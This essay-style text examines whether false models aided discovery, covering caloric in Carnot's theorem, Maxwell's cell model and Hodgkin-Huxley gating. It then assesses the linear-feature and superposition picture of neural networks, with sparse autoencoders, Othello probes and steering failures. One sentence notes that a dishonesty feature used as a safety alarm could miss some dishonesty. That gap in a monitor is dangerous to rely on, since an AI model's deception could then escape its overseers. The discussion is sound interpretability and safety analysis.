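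A theory's place on the list doesn't show that its false part helped. To find out, we have to ask what the falsehood led somebody to do, and whether anyone could have got the same result without it. We can use the original papers to do this for caloric, the electromagnetic ether, and a theory of the nerve impulse that is still in the textbooks, although its authors warned readers not to trust their picture of the mechanism.

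### Carnot and the fall of caloric

By 1824 steam engines were driving much of British industry, but engineers were still improving them largely by trial and error. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, wanted to know how much work a given amount of heat could produce, and whether air, alcohol vapour or mercury vapour would do better than steam.

Carnot assumed that heat is caloric, a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. In his model, caloric enters the steam at the boiler, travels with it through the cylinder and ends up in the cold water of the condenser, so the engine uses up no heat. The engine gets work from caloric moving from a hot body to a cold one, as a water wheel gets work from falling water without using up the water. Carnot made this comparison himself and called the difference in temperature the height of the fall.

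His main argument runs like this:

1. Heat that flows straight from a hot body to a cold one does no work. So the best engine never lets bodies of noticeably different temperatures touch.
2. Such an engine can also run backwards. If someone supplies the work, it carries the same amount of caloric from the cold body back to the hot one.
3. Suppose that another engine could get more work from the same caloric between the same two temperatures.
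4. Part of its work could drive the ideal engine backwards, which would return all the caloric to the hot body.
5. Both bodies would then be as they were at the start, with some work left over. The two engines could repeat this forever and produce unlimited work from nothing.
6. That is impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one.

Steam plays no special part in this argument. The limit is therefore the same for every working substance, and only the two temperatures affect it. In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency, which is the work done divided by the heat taken in, is:

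efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

The temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. Between boiling water at 373 K and melting ice at 273 K, the limit is 1 − 273/373, or 26.8 per cent. Carnot did not have this formula, which physicists worked out in the 1850s after they had given up caloric.

The formula also shows what was wrong with Carnot's model. If an ideal engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat at 373 K, it does 268 joules of work and only 732 joules reach the cold body, whereas Carnot expected all 1,000 to reach it.

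This mistake breaks the proof. Suppose the better engine turns 300 of its 1,000 joules into work and releases 700. The ideal engine, running backwards, needs 268 joules of work to take 732 from the cold body and return 1,000 to the hot one. The hot body has regained its heat and 32 joules of work are left over, as in Carnot's argument. But that work came from 32 joules of heat lost by the cold body, so the ban on perpetual motion doesn't rule it out. To restore the conclusion, Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson in 1851 had to add a new principle, the second law of thermodynamics. In Clausius's version, heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes.

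Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, points out that Carnot could skip this step because he assumed that caloric is conserved. He needed only the familiar ban on perpetual motion, not a second law or a strict law of energy conservation. The false assumption therefore did more than simplify a calculation, because a physicist in 1824 who knew that heat can turn into work would have found a gap in the proof and had to invent the second law to close it.

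Carnot's theorem also led to new predictions. Carnot inferred from it that all gases absorb the same amount of heat when they expand at constant temperature between the same volumes and pressures. Nobody had measured this directly, and it is very nearly right for ordinary gases. In 1849 James Thomson, William's brother, applied the theorem to ice while still assuming that heat is conserved. Water expands as it freezes, so it can push a piston. If it froze at the same temperature whatever the pressure, an engine could get work from it without any fall of caloric. James concluded that pressure must lower the freezing point, by 0.0075 °C for each extra atmosphere. William tested this the next year and measured a drop of about 0.129 °C at 16.8 atmospheres, where the predicted drop was 0.126 °C.

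Caloric may not have been the only false idea that helped Sadi Carnot. Norton traces his method to his father, Lazare, who published a general theory of machines in 1783. Lazare treated all machines as systems of perfectly hard bodies, which lose motion whenever they collide. He concluded that a machine wastes least when its parts never strike one another, and that such motions can also run in reverse. On Norton's reading, Sadi replaced his father's collisions with jumps in temperature.

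Hard bodies were a poor foundation for mechanics. In the kinetic theory of gases, molecules bounce off one another without losing energy, whereas a gas of Lazare's hard molecules would gradually stop moving and cease to be a gas. But if Lazare had started with perfectly elastic bodies, collisions in his theory would have wasted nothing, and his son Sadi could not have learned from it to avoid such waste. Norton thinks nobody can tell whether Sadi would have looked for a general theory of heat engines without his father's theory as an example.

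### The dispute over whether caloric was needed

Psillos argues that the caloric theory's successes did not depend on heat being a material substance, and that its leading supporters were cautious about that claim. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to those successes, so the theory still supports Laudan's argument. He adds that even if part of a theory has survived, we can't infer from this that the part is true.

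The speed of sound shows how hard it is to settle this. Newton's formula, the square root of pressure divided by density, gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, but the true speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained that the air heats up as a sound wave compresses it. In the caloric theory, compression turns hidden caloric into a form that a thermometer can detect. The warmed air pushes back harder, which multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of about 1.4 and gives the right speed.

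The calculation needs only the fact that quickly compressed air warms up before the heat can escape. This is true on any theory of heat, which favours Psillos. Chang's side can say that the fluid gave Laplace a reason to expect the warming, but physicists also knew about it from experiment, and Carnot counted it among their best established facts.

Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, defend structural realism, the view that successful theories get at most the structure of the unobservable world right. They compare how the caloric and modern theories of heat explain why bodies expand when heated. In the caloric theory, more heat meant more particles of a fluid, which repel one another, while in the modern theory it means faster molecules and more violent collisions. In both theories, more heat produces a stronger outward push and therefore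 a larger volume. They conclude that the caloric theory succeeded because it had these relations right.

Votsis and Schurz are more critical of the caloric theory's account of melting. Joseph Black heated ice and found that its temperature did not rise while it melted. Since the theory held that caloric could not be destroyed, he concluded that it had combined with the water in a hidden, or latent, form, and that freezing the water would release it. They call this mechanism ad hoc because Black had no independent evidence for it. But his belief that heat is conserved gave him a reason to look for the missing heat, and he was right that it could be recovered.

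Votsis and Schurz list five successes of the caloric theory and examine two. Carnot's theorem isn't among the five, and it is a harder case for a realist because Carnot used a false premise, that no heat disappears in an engine. The best reply is that another quantity, entropy, does pass through an ideal engine unchanged. The heat taken in divided by its temperature (1,000/373) and the heat released divided by its temperature (732/273) both come to 2.68 joules per kelvin. Multiplying this by the fall of 100 kelvins gives 268 joules, exactly the work done. The waterfall comparison therefore holds exactly if caloric means entropy, as the physicist Hugh Callendar suggested in 1911.

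Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that dropping a word can hide how much of a theory survived. If physicists had kept "caloric" as the name for entropy, perhaps nobody would list Carnot's theory among the failures. However, Carnot measured caloric by how much ice it could melt, which measures heat. Real engines also create entropy, so entropy is conserved only in the ideal case. Translating caloric as entropy explains why Carnot's proof worked, but he could not have made that translation himself.

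Psillos and Chang are probably each partly right. Carnot did not need the idea that heat consists of particles that repel one another. He did need heat to be conserved, which people found easy to believe because they thought of heat as a substance.

### Maxwell's spinning cells

In 1861 and 1862 James Clerk Maxwell published *On Physical Lines of Force*, a four-part paper that contains an odd model. Following Michael Faraday, Maxwell wanted to explain electric and magnetic forces by a medium that fills space. Many other physicists explained them as acting across empty space.

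Maxwell imagined space full of tiny cells, each spinning about an axis that points along the magnetic field. The cells spin faster where the field is stronger. A spinning cell bulges at its equator and shortens along its axis, which produces the pull along magnetic lines and the sideways push between them that Faraday had described. But two neighbours that spin in the same direction would rub against each other where they touch. Engineers put an idle wheel between two gears to make them turn the same way, so Maxwell put a layer of small round particles, which he treated as electricity, between the cells. Where neighbouring cells spin at different speeds, they carry the particles between them along, and this flow is an electric current.

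In the third part of the paper Maxwell turned to insulators, where the particles cannot move from cell to cell. He gave the cells elasticity. An electric force now pushes the particles a short way and twists the cells, until the cells push back equally hard. While the force is changing, the particles are moving, and moving particles are a current. So he added a new term to the law that relates currents to magnetic fields. In modern symbols:

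curl B = μ₀(J + ε₀ ∂E/∂t)

The left side describes how the magnetic field B circulates around a point. J is the ordinary current, and μ₀ and ε₀ are constants. The last term, the displacement current, depends on how fast the electric field E is changing.

An elastic medium with mass can carry transverse waves, which travel at a speed V = √(m/ρ), where m is the medium's stiffness against twisting and ρ is its density. Nobody could measure either quantity for Maxwell's cells. But his model tied the density to magnetic forces and the stiffness to electric ones, so he could replace both with the ratio between the electromagnetic and electrostatic units of charge, which Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured in 1856. This gave him a speed of 310,740 kilometres per second, 1.3 per cent below the 314,858 that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light in air (both figures are a few per cent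 too high). Maxwell wrote that "we can scarcely avoid the inference" that light consists of waves in the same medium.

The agreement depended partly on an assumption that Maxwell could not check. The link between the stiffness and the electrical measurements depended on how easily the cells could be compressed. He assumed they were like an ideal solid whose parts act on each other only in pairs, though he said only that this was probable. If he had made them nearly incompressible, like jelly, the calculated speed would have fallen by a factor of √3, to about 179,000 kilometres per second.

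Maxwell called the rolling particles awkward and did not propose them as something that exists in nature, but he thought the hypothesis would help more than hinder anyone who understood its "provisional and temporary character". He took the spinning more seriously, because Faraday had shown that a magnetic field can rotate the plane in which light vibrates, and he went on believing that something in the field rotates.

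Three years later, in *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, Maxwell derived the same wave speed without the cells. He kept the displacement current and the energy of the field. He wanted readers to take the energy literally, but explained that words such as "electric elasticity" were now only illustrations. He did not return to the earlier model because, as he explained in his *Treatise* of 1873, infinitely many other mechanisms could also connect the parts of the field in the right way. The model was a how-possibly explanation, and it had already shown that such a mechanism could exist.

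Others could have reached the displacement current without cells, and modern textbooks usually derive it without them. When a battery charges two separated metal plates, current flows in the wires but not across the gap. The older law only makes sense for currents that flow in closed loops, and adding Maxwell's term closes the loop. The numerical coincidence with the speed of light could also be found without cells. In 1857 Gustav Kirchhoff calculated from Weber's theory that an electrical disturbance would travel along a perfectly conducting wire at about that speed, but he did not conclude that light is electrical. Ludvig Lorenz reached that conclusion in 1867, with equations much like Maxwell's and no mechanical model.

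So the theory did not need the cells in principle, and it probably would not have been delayed by many years had Maxwell never thought of them. But he did reach the theory through them, because the elasticity of an imaginary solid led him to expect a current in an insulator when no experiment required one.

Maxwell's calculation also depended on a theory he rejected. Weber believed that electric particles act on each other directly at a distance, with a force that depends on their relative velocity. In *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, Maxwell credits this theory with guiding Weber to a consistent system of electrical units and to careful measurements. One of those measurements gave the figure that Maxwell compared with the speed of light.

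### Gates in the nerve membrane

A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane that travels along the fibre. By the early 1950s physiologists knew that sodium flows in and then potassium flows out, but they did not know what lets them through. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, studied the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is nearly half a millimetre thick. They used an electronic circuit to hold the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value, so that no impulse could occur, and measured the membrane's conductance, g, for each kind of ion, which is how easily that ion crosses.

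Hodgkin and Huxley originally thought that a negatively charged carrier molecule picks up a sodium ion and ferries it across the membrane. This model fitted the sodium currents measured 0.2 milliseconds after the voltage changed reasonably well. But the carriers would have to move inwards before they could bring any sodium with them, and since the sodium current takes a while to build up, there should have been a large outward current first. The experiments, which had been based on the carrier model, showed no sign of this outward current and so ruled the model out.

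They then looked for equations that would fit. When the voltage changes, the potassium conductance rises after a delay, but when the voltage returns to normal the conductance starts to fall immediately. They got this pattern by writing:

g_K = ḡ_K n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here ḡ_K is the largest possible conductance, n is a number between 0 and 1, and α and β are rates that depend on the voltage. To give this a physical meaning, they supposed that potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles are all in the right position. If each particle has probability n of being in position, the probability that all four are is n⁴. In one fibre, n was 0.315 at rest, so n⁴ was 0.0098. At the largest voltage change, n was 0.961 and n⁴ was 0.853. A rise in n of about threefold therefore increased the conductance almost ninetyfold.

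Sodium needed another factor because its conductance rises and then falls again even if the voltage stays put:

g_Na = ḡ_Na m³h

In the model, sodium can pass only when three particles have moved into place (m³) and a fourth, of a different kind, is not blocking the way (h). Adding the sodium and potassium currents, a small leak, and the current that charges the membrane gave an equation for the voltage.

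Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the speed of an impulse by trial and error, working by hand. They guessed a speed, and if the calculated voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity instead of returning to rest, they adjusted the guess and started again. They arrived at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2 in the same fibre. The 11 per cent error is small considering that they had fitted every constant to experiments in which no impulse travelled along the nerve. The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse, and the right length for the pause before a nerve can fire again.

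They nevertheless warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. Equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. A fifth or sixth power would have matched the delay better than the fourth, but they did not think it was worth the added complication. They also wrote the sodium conductance with two variables because this was easier to apply than a single, more complicated one. The mechanism they had in mind had some influence on the equations, since they chose the formula for α partly because it resembled an existing equation for a charged particle in an electric field. But the predicted speed depends only on the equations, just as the wavelength of Bohr's helium line depended only on the energies.

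The picture was more useful for suggesting what to look for. A voltage change of only 4 millivolts could multiply the sodium conductance by 2.7. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out from this that whatever controls the conductance must behave as if it carried about six electronic charges. If charges move inside the membrane, their motion is a small current. Hodgkin and Huxley had not seen this current, and estimated that it could not be more than a few per cent of the sodium current. In 1973 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla blocked the flow of ions, averaged many recordings, and found the small current, which physiologists call the gating current.

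Later work on the membrane's proteins confirmed other parts of the picture. Ions pass through channels, and a potassium channel has four matching subunits around a central pore, each with a charged section that moves when the voltage changes. Roderick MacKinnon's group published a detailed structure of one in 2005. The exponent in n⁴, introduced half a century earlier, matches the number of subunits largely by luck. In 1960 Kenneth Cole and John Moore found that if they first made the inside of the fibre much more negative than usual, the delay grew so long that fitting it required n to the power of 25, though nobody thinks the channel has 25 gates.

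Other parts turned out to be wrong. Hodgkin and Huxley had pictured negative charges moving inwards, but the moving charges are positive and travel outwards, a difference their electrical measurements could not detect. A channel's moving parts carry about twelve charges in total, twice their estimate. The sodium channel has four voltage-sensitive sections, rather than three particles and a separate blocker. Three of the sections act quickly and the fourth, slower one helps to shut the channel, which is close to m³h. However, the shutting depends on the movements that open the channel, whereas the equations treat it as independent.

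None of these mistakes stopped people from using the equations, and physiologists still fit equations of the same form to channels that Hodgkin and Huxley never studied. But it isn't obvious that the mistakes helped. To look for a gating current, physiologists had to believe that charge moves in the membrane, which is true. The false details about the number and sign of the particles contributed nothing to that search, so this case supports the realists. The carrier would be harder for them to explain, because it led to Hodgkin and Huxley's first experiments even though sodium doesn't cross the membrane that way during an impulse.

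### When caloric got in the way

The assumption that had shortened Carnot's proof later made it harder for physicists to accept that heat can turn into work. In 1798 Count Rumford bored cannon in Munich and found that friction seemed to produce heat without limit, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid that cannot be created. *The Replacement of Caloric Theory by a Mechanical Theory of Heat* notes that supporters of caloric assumed an explanation would eventually turn up. In 1824 Carnot treated friction as disturbing the balance of caloric between bodies, so it raised no difficulty for him.

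Mendoza's *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (1961) describes the standard story, in which half a century passed before James Joule repeated and extended Rumford's work. Caloric should not be blamed for all of that delay. Votsis and Schurz point out that the rival theory of heat as motion was still largely undeveloped, so physicists had little to switch to.

There is better evidence that the false assumption of conserved heat delayed one man, William Thomson, by about three years. Thomson heard Joule speak in 1847 and took his experiments seriously, yet in 1848 he wrote that turning heat into work was "probably impossible, certainly undiscovered". He trusted Carnot's theorem, which seemed to require that heat be conserved, while Joule's results implied that it was not. The theorem was true, but Thomson could not separate it from the false assumption. Clausius saw in 1850 that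 one could keep the theorem and give up the conservation of heat, and Thomson had adopted the same solution by 1851.

Carnot may have reached this view before either of them. In private notes, unpublished until long after his death in 1832, he moved towards the mechanical theory of heat. For this reason, *Sadi Carnot, ‘Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics’* treats his use of caloric as a minor error. But Thomson had read the published version of the theory, which still relied on caloric.

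### What famous cases leave out

Carnot, Maxwell, and Hodgkin and Huxley are in the history books because they succeeded. Their cases can show that a false assumption sometimes contributes to a discovery, but not how often it does or whether relying on one is generally a good strategy.

Laudan's list has the same limitation, since he chose theories that were both successful and false. Most successful theories could be false even if true theories were much more likely to succeed. Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 false theories and 10 true ones, and that 2 per cent of the false ones and 80 per cent of the true ones succeed. The successful theories will then include 20 false ones and only 8 true ones. Someone who looked only at these successes would not see that a true theory was forty times as likely to succeed. The philosopher Peter Lewis made an objection of this kind to Laudan's argument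 in 2001.

Realists select cases too. *The Machine Scientists* says they shorten Laudan's list by counting only mature theories, which belong to research programmes that keep making successful new predictions. This removes most of the entries, though Psillos accepts that caloric remains. The test is reasonable, but people who apply it already know which theories scientists later rejected, and this may influence which ones they count as mature.

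Deciding which parts of a theory were responsible for its success raises the same problem. Cañas finds that the dispute over caloric depends partly on rival reconstructions of what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material, and argues that philosophers need standards for judging such reconstructions. Without them, realists will tend to cite the passages in which Lavoisier sounds cautious, while critics cite the others.

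To measure how much a model's truth affects its value as a guide to research, a historian would need a sample of models chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those that failed. The records are poor because scientists seldom publish their failed models. Readers know about the carrier model of the nerve membrane because Hodgkin and Huxley published a paragraph explaining why they had abandoned it.

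## Features as directions: an idealised model of neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks publish many of their negative results. In their most influential idealised model, which is only a few years old, a network represents each feature, such as text being in Arabic, as a direction in its activation space. The network has many more of these directions than the space has dimensions.

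The model has guided a great deal of research since 2022. Only some of its predictions turned out to be right, and researchers still disagree about which of its claims to take literally.

### More directions than dimensions

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied a language model that turned each word into a list of numbers. They took the list for "king", subtracted the list for "man" and added the list for "woman", and the result was close to the list for "queen". Roughly the same step led from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", so it looked like a direction for gender.

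Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a general model on findings like this one. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. They assumed that people can break a network's activations down into features that make sense separately, and that each feature has its own direction. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and their directions are W₁, W₂ and so on, then the activation is:

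h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. One reason to expect this is that a network's layers mostly multiply and add. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step, whereas features stored in other ways generally take more layers to read.

If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a network with 4,096 numbers in its activations could represent only 4,096 features, and text surely has more properties worth tracking than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, in which the directions are only nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096,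 or 0.016, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The drawback is interference. When one feature is present, others whose directions overlap with it seem slightly present too. A network can tolerate this if its features are sparse, meaning that each rarely occurs. A feature for Martin Luther King, for example, is sparse because most words in a text do not refer to him.

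Superposition would also explain why so many neurons respond to several unrelated things, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the conditions for superposition: far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features. With 1,000 features and at most two active at a time, there are 500,501 possible combinations.

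### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues made up data with features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A tiny network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

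h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, measures how far h points along each direction. The numbers in b are adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)²

where the sum covers all inputs and features, and I_i is the importance of feature i.

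In one experiment, a network was trained to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

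Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 360/5 = 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If every direction has length 1, the offsets are zero and each feature that is present has the value 1, the network recovers these values for features A to E, in order around the pentagon:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
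|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and a small negative offset can remove the two values of 0.31. When A and C are both present, the result is badly wrong, because B gets a higher value than either of them. But at 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features occur together in only 8 per cent of inputs, against 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the overlaps as distortion traded for more capacity, much as a compressed photograph loses some detail.

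Without ReLU, the network never uses superposition, because interference always increases the loss by more than representing the extra features reduces it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy model, and said it was "very unclear" which results would carry over to real networks. They had shown how neurons could come to have several roles, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation.

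Some of the toy model's assumptions are ordinary idealisations. For example, its features occur independently, although pictures that contain a dog's ears usually contain its snout as well. The assumption that there are separate features to store is not an ordinary idealisation, and the experiment could not test it because Elhage and colleagues had put the features into the data.

### Turning the picture into a tool

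If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, a researcher might recover the list by training a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations in that way. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, give the equations for a common version:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is an activation from the language model and x̂ is its reconstruction. The list z usually has many more entries than x, but TopK sets all except the k largest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one candidate feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. W_enc and the three b terms are the other trained parameters.

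Training this version reduces the squared error, ‖x̂ − x‖². An earlier version leaves out TopK and adds a penalty to the loss:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, and λ sets its weight in the loss. Using a candidate feature at a strength of 0.5 adds 0.5λ to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.5λ.

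Neither loss measures whether a feature is meaningful, so it was not obvious that the method would find anything people could understand. Researchers work out afterwards what a candidate feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it or asking another language model to describe what those texts have in common. In 2023 researchers trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activation, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the question. They thought a complete list of the model's features would be orders of magnitude longer.

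In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They set out to show that the model doesn't plan ahead, but found evidence that it does. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the second line ended in "habit" instead. This would have been hard to find without a list of candidate features, and the intervention is evidence that at least the "rabbit" feature had a causal role in the network.

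Knowing the features is not enough to determine how they are connected. Researchers pointed out in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2025) that if two layers both use superposition, the connections between their features overlap as well. Many of the connections a researcher finds will therefore reflect interference.

### The Othello board

The linear model's best-known success involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board.

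They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, was poor at telling whether each square was black, white or empty, but a nonlinear probe did well. The network therefore seemed to represent the board without using directions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but sorted the discs differently. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels a linear probe was almost perfect:

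| Method | Squares right, at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most likely state | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The old labels obscured the linear structure because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, so a direction for "mine" doesn't help a linear probe detect black discs. A nonlinear probe can combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is to get the colour. The linear probe can still detect empty squares. On a half-full board, it would score 75 per cent by classifying every empty square correctly and the colour of each disc at chance, and its actual score was about that.

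Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they added a direction to the activations to flip a disc, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated method of editing the activations averaged 0.12 errors. The linear probes also revealed an unexpected direction for discs that the latest move had flipped.

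By Lakatos's standard, they made progress when they redefined the features after the old ones failed, because the new labels explained the failed probe and also led to a successful way of controlling the network. This answers a critic who could say that they had only saved a favourite idea, like the astronomer in Lakatos's story who kept inventing reasons for a planet's wandering. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. This supports the claim that such networks represent the board, but doesn't by itself show that they do so linearly.

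It is less clear how much credit the linear model deserves for the discovery. Someone who expected features to be directions had reason to be dissatisfied with the nonlinear probe and to try describing the board another way. Nanda and colleagues say their results show that the hypothesis has "real predictive power". But they do not say in the paper that this expectation prompted the search, and they thank Chris Olah, who had worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*, for pointing out what the results implied for the hypothesis, so they may have made at least some of the connection afterwards. Nanda says in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took only about 20 hours, and anyone who had noticed that the game is the same for both players might have tried the new labels without the linear model.

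Nanda and colleagues also explain why a failed linear probe is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose a network calculates gravity, and one of its neurons gives the squared distance between two objects. Someone could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. So when a linear probe fails, a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that the researchers were looking for the wrong feature.

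### Circles and missing features

Some features take more than one direction to represent. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and examined each group's shape. In two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. A single direction running from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, and "three days later" is a turn of about 154 degrees.

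Language models seem to use such circles to calculate. Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month problems correctly. When the researchers moved the activations around the circle, the answers changed accordingly.

Wimsatt could count this as a good use of a false model. Engels and colleagues started from a tool that assumes one direction per feature, looked at what didn't fit and traced the error to that assumption. They could then fix the assumption by letting a feature span a few dimensions, while keeping the idea that activations break down into parts.

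Other failures come from the sparse autoencoder's loss. A feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several narrower features in a larger one. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large enough autoencoder might learn nine features instead, one for each combination, such as a red triangle. This lets it describe each object with one active feature rather than two, but hides how the network combines colour and shape. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one feature for every piece of data and explain nothing.

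David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a related problem they called feature absorption. They chose the task of identifying a word's first letter because they knew the right answer for every word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not respond to the word "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

The penalty in the loss can cause this. Suppose the language model represents "short" and "starts with S" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder that uses both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it instead uses one feature that points halfway between them, with a strength of √2, it rebuilds the activation equally well and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. So an autoencoder can achieve a lower loss by learning the wrong features, even if every assumption about the language model is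 right. Chanin and colleagues found that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. A feature for dishonesty that was used as an alarm might therefore not activate on a kind of dishonesty that had its own feature.

### Simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly against much simpler methods in two large evaluations that Peng and colleagues summarise. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they fitted one logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B and another to the features from a sparse autoencoder. The classifiers fitted to features did no better, even when there was little data or some of the labels were wrong.

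Wu and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in a smaller version of Gemma 2. Four simple methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, did better than a sparse autoencoder. They also tried to make Gemma mention a given concept while still answering the user fluently. Asking it to do so and training it further on examples each worked better than steering it with a feature from the autoencoder. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

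These results are weaker evidence on whether features are directions than they may seem. Logistic regression on activations is a linear probe, since it multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds the results. Its success suggests that many of the concepts did lie roughly along directions, and that the autoencoder had missed them or recorded them less accurately. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's features contain less information than the activations it is trained to reconstruct, so it starts at a disadvantage.

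### Coffee and coffins

The steering results led Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) to test Anthropic's claims on a public language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used ready-made sparse autoencoders for all of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model, o4-mini, had written a short description of each feature.

They first reproduced the basic findings. A feature in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some specialised words such as "ristretto". The language model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with coffee when they turned the feature up. Some of the more abstract features also behaved as described, including one for sadness and one for the phrase "would have".

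Some features responded to more than their labels described. One for "references to coffee" in layer 29 also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned this feature down and asked about a funeral, the language model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph. They also found that steering was sensitive to the layer, strength and context, and that features with similar themes were difficult to tell apart.

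They tested only a few examples, so their results do not show how common such failures are. They argue, fairly, that a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to rely on the method for safety.

Ronge and colleagues suggest three possible sources of the error: the feature might combine several concepts, the description might be wrong, or the steering might have failed. In the coffin case, the description was probably wrong. The feature responded to words that begin with "coff", and turning it down removed one of those words, so the direction did something consistent, though it didn't represent coffee. This kind of error is compatible with the linear model, but not with the hope that each direction stands for a concept a person would recognise. Some critics have a more basic worry, that sparse autoencoders can find plausible features even in networks with random parameters.

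### A weak claim and a strong one

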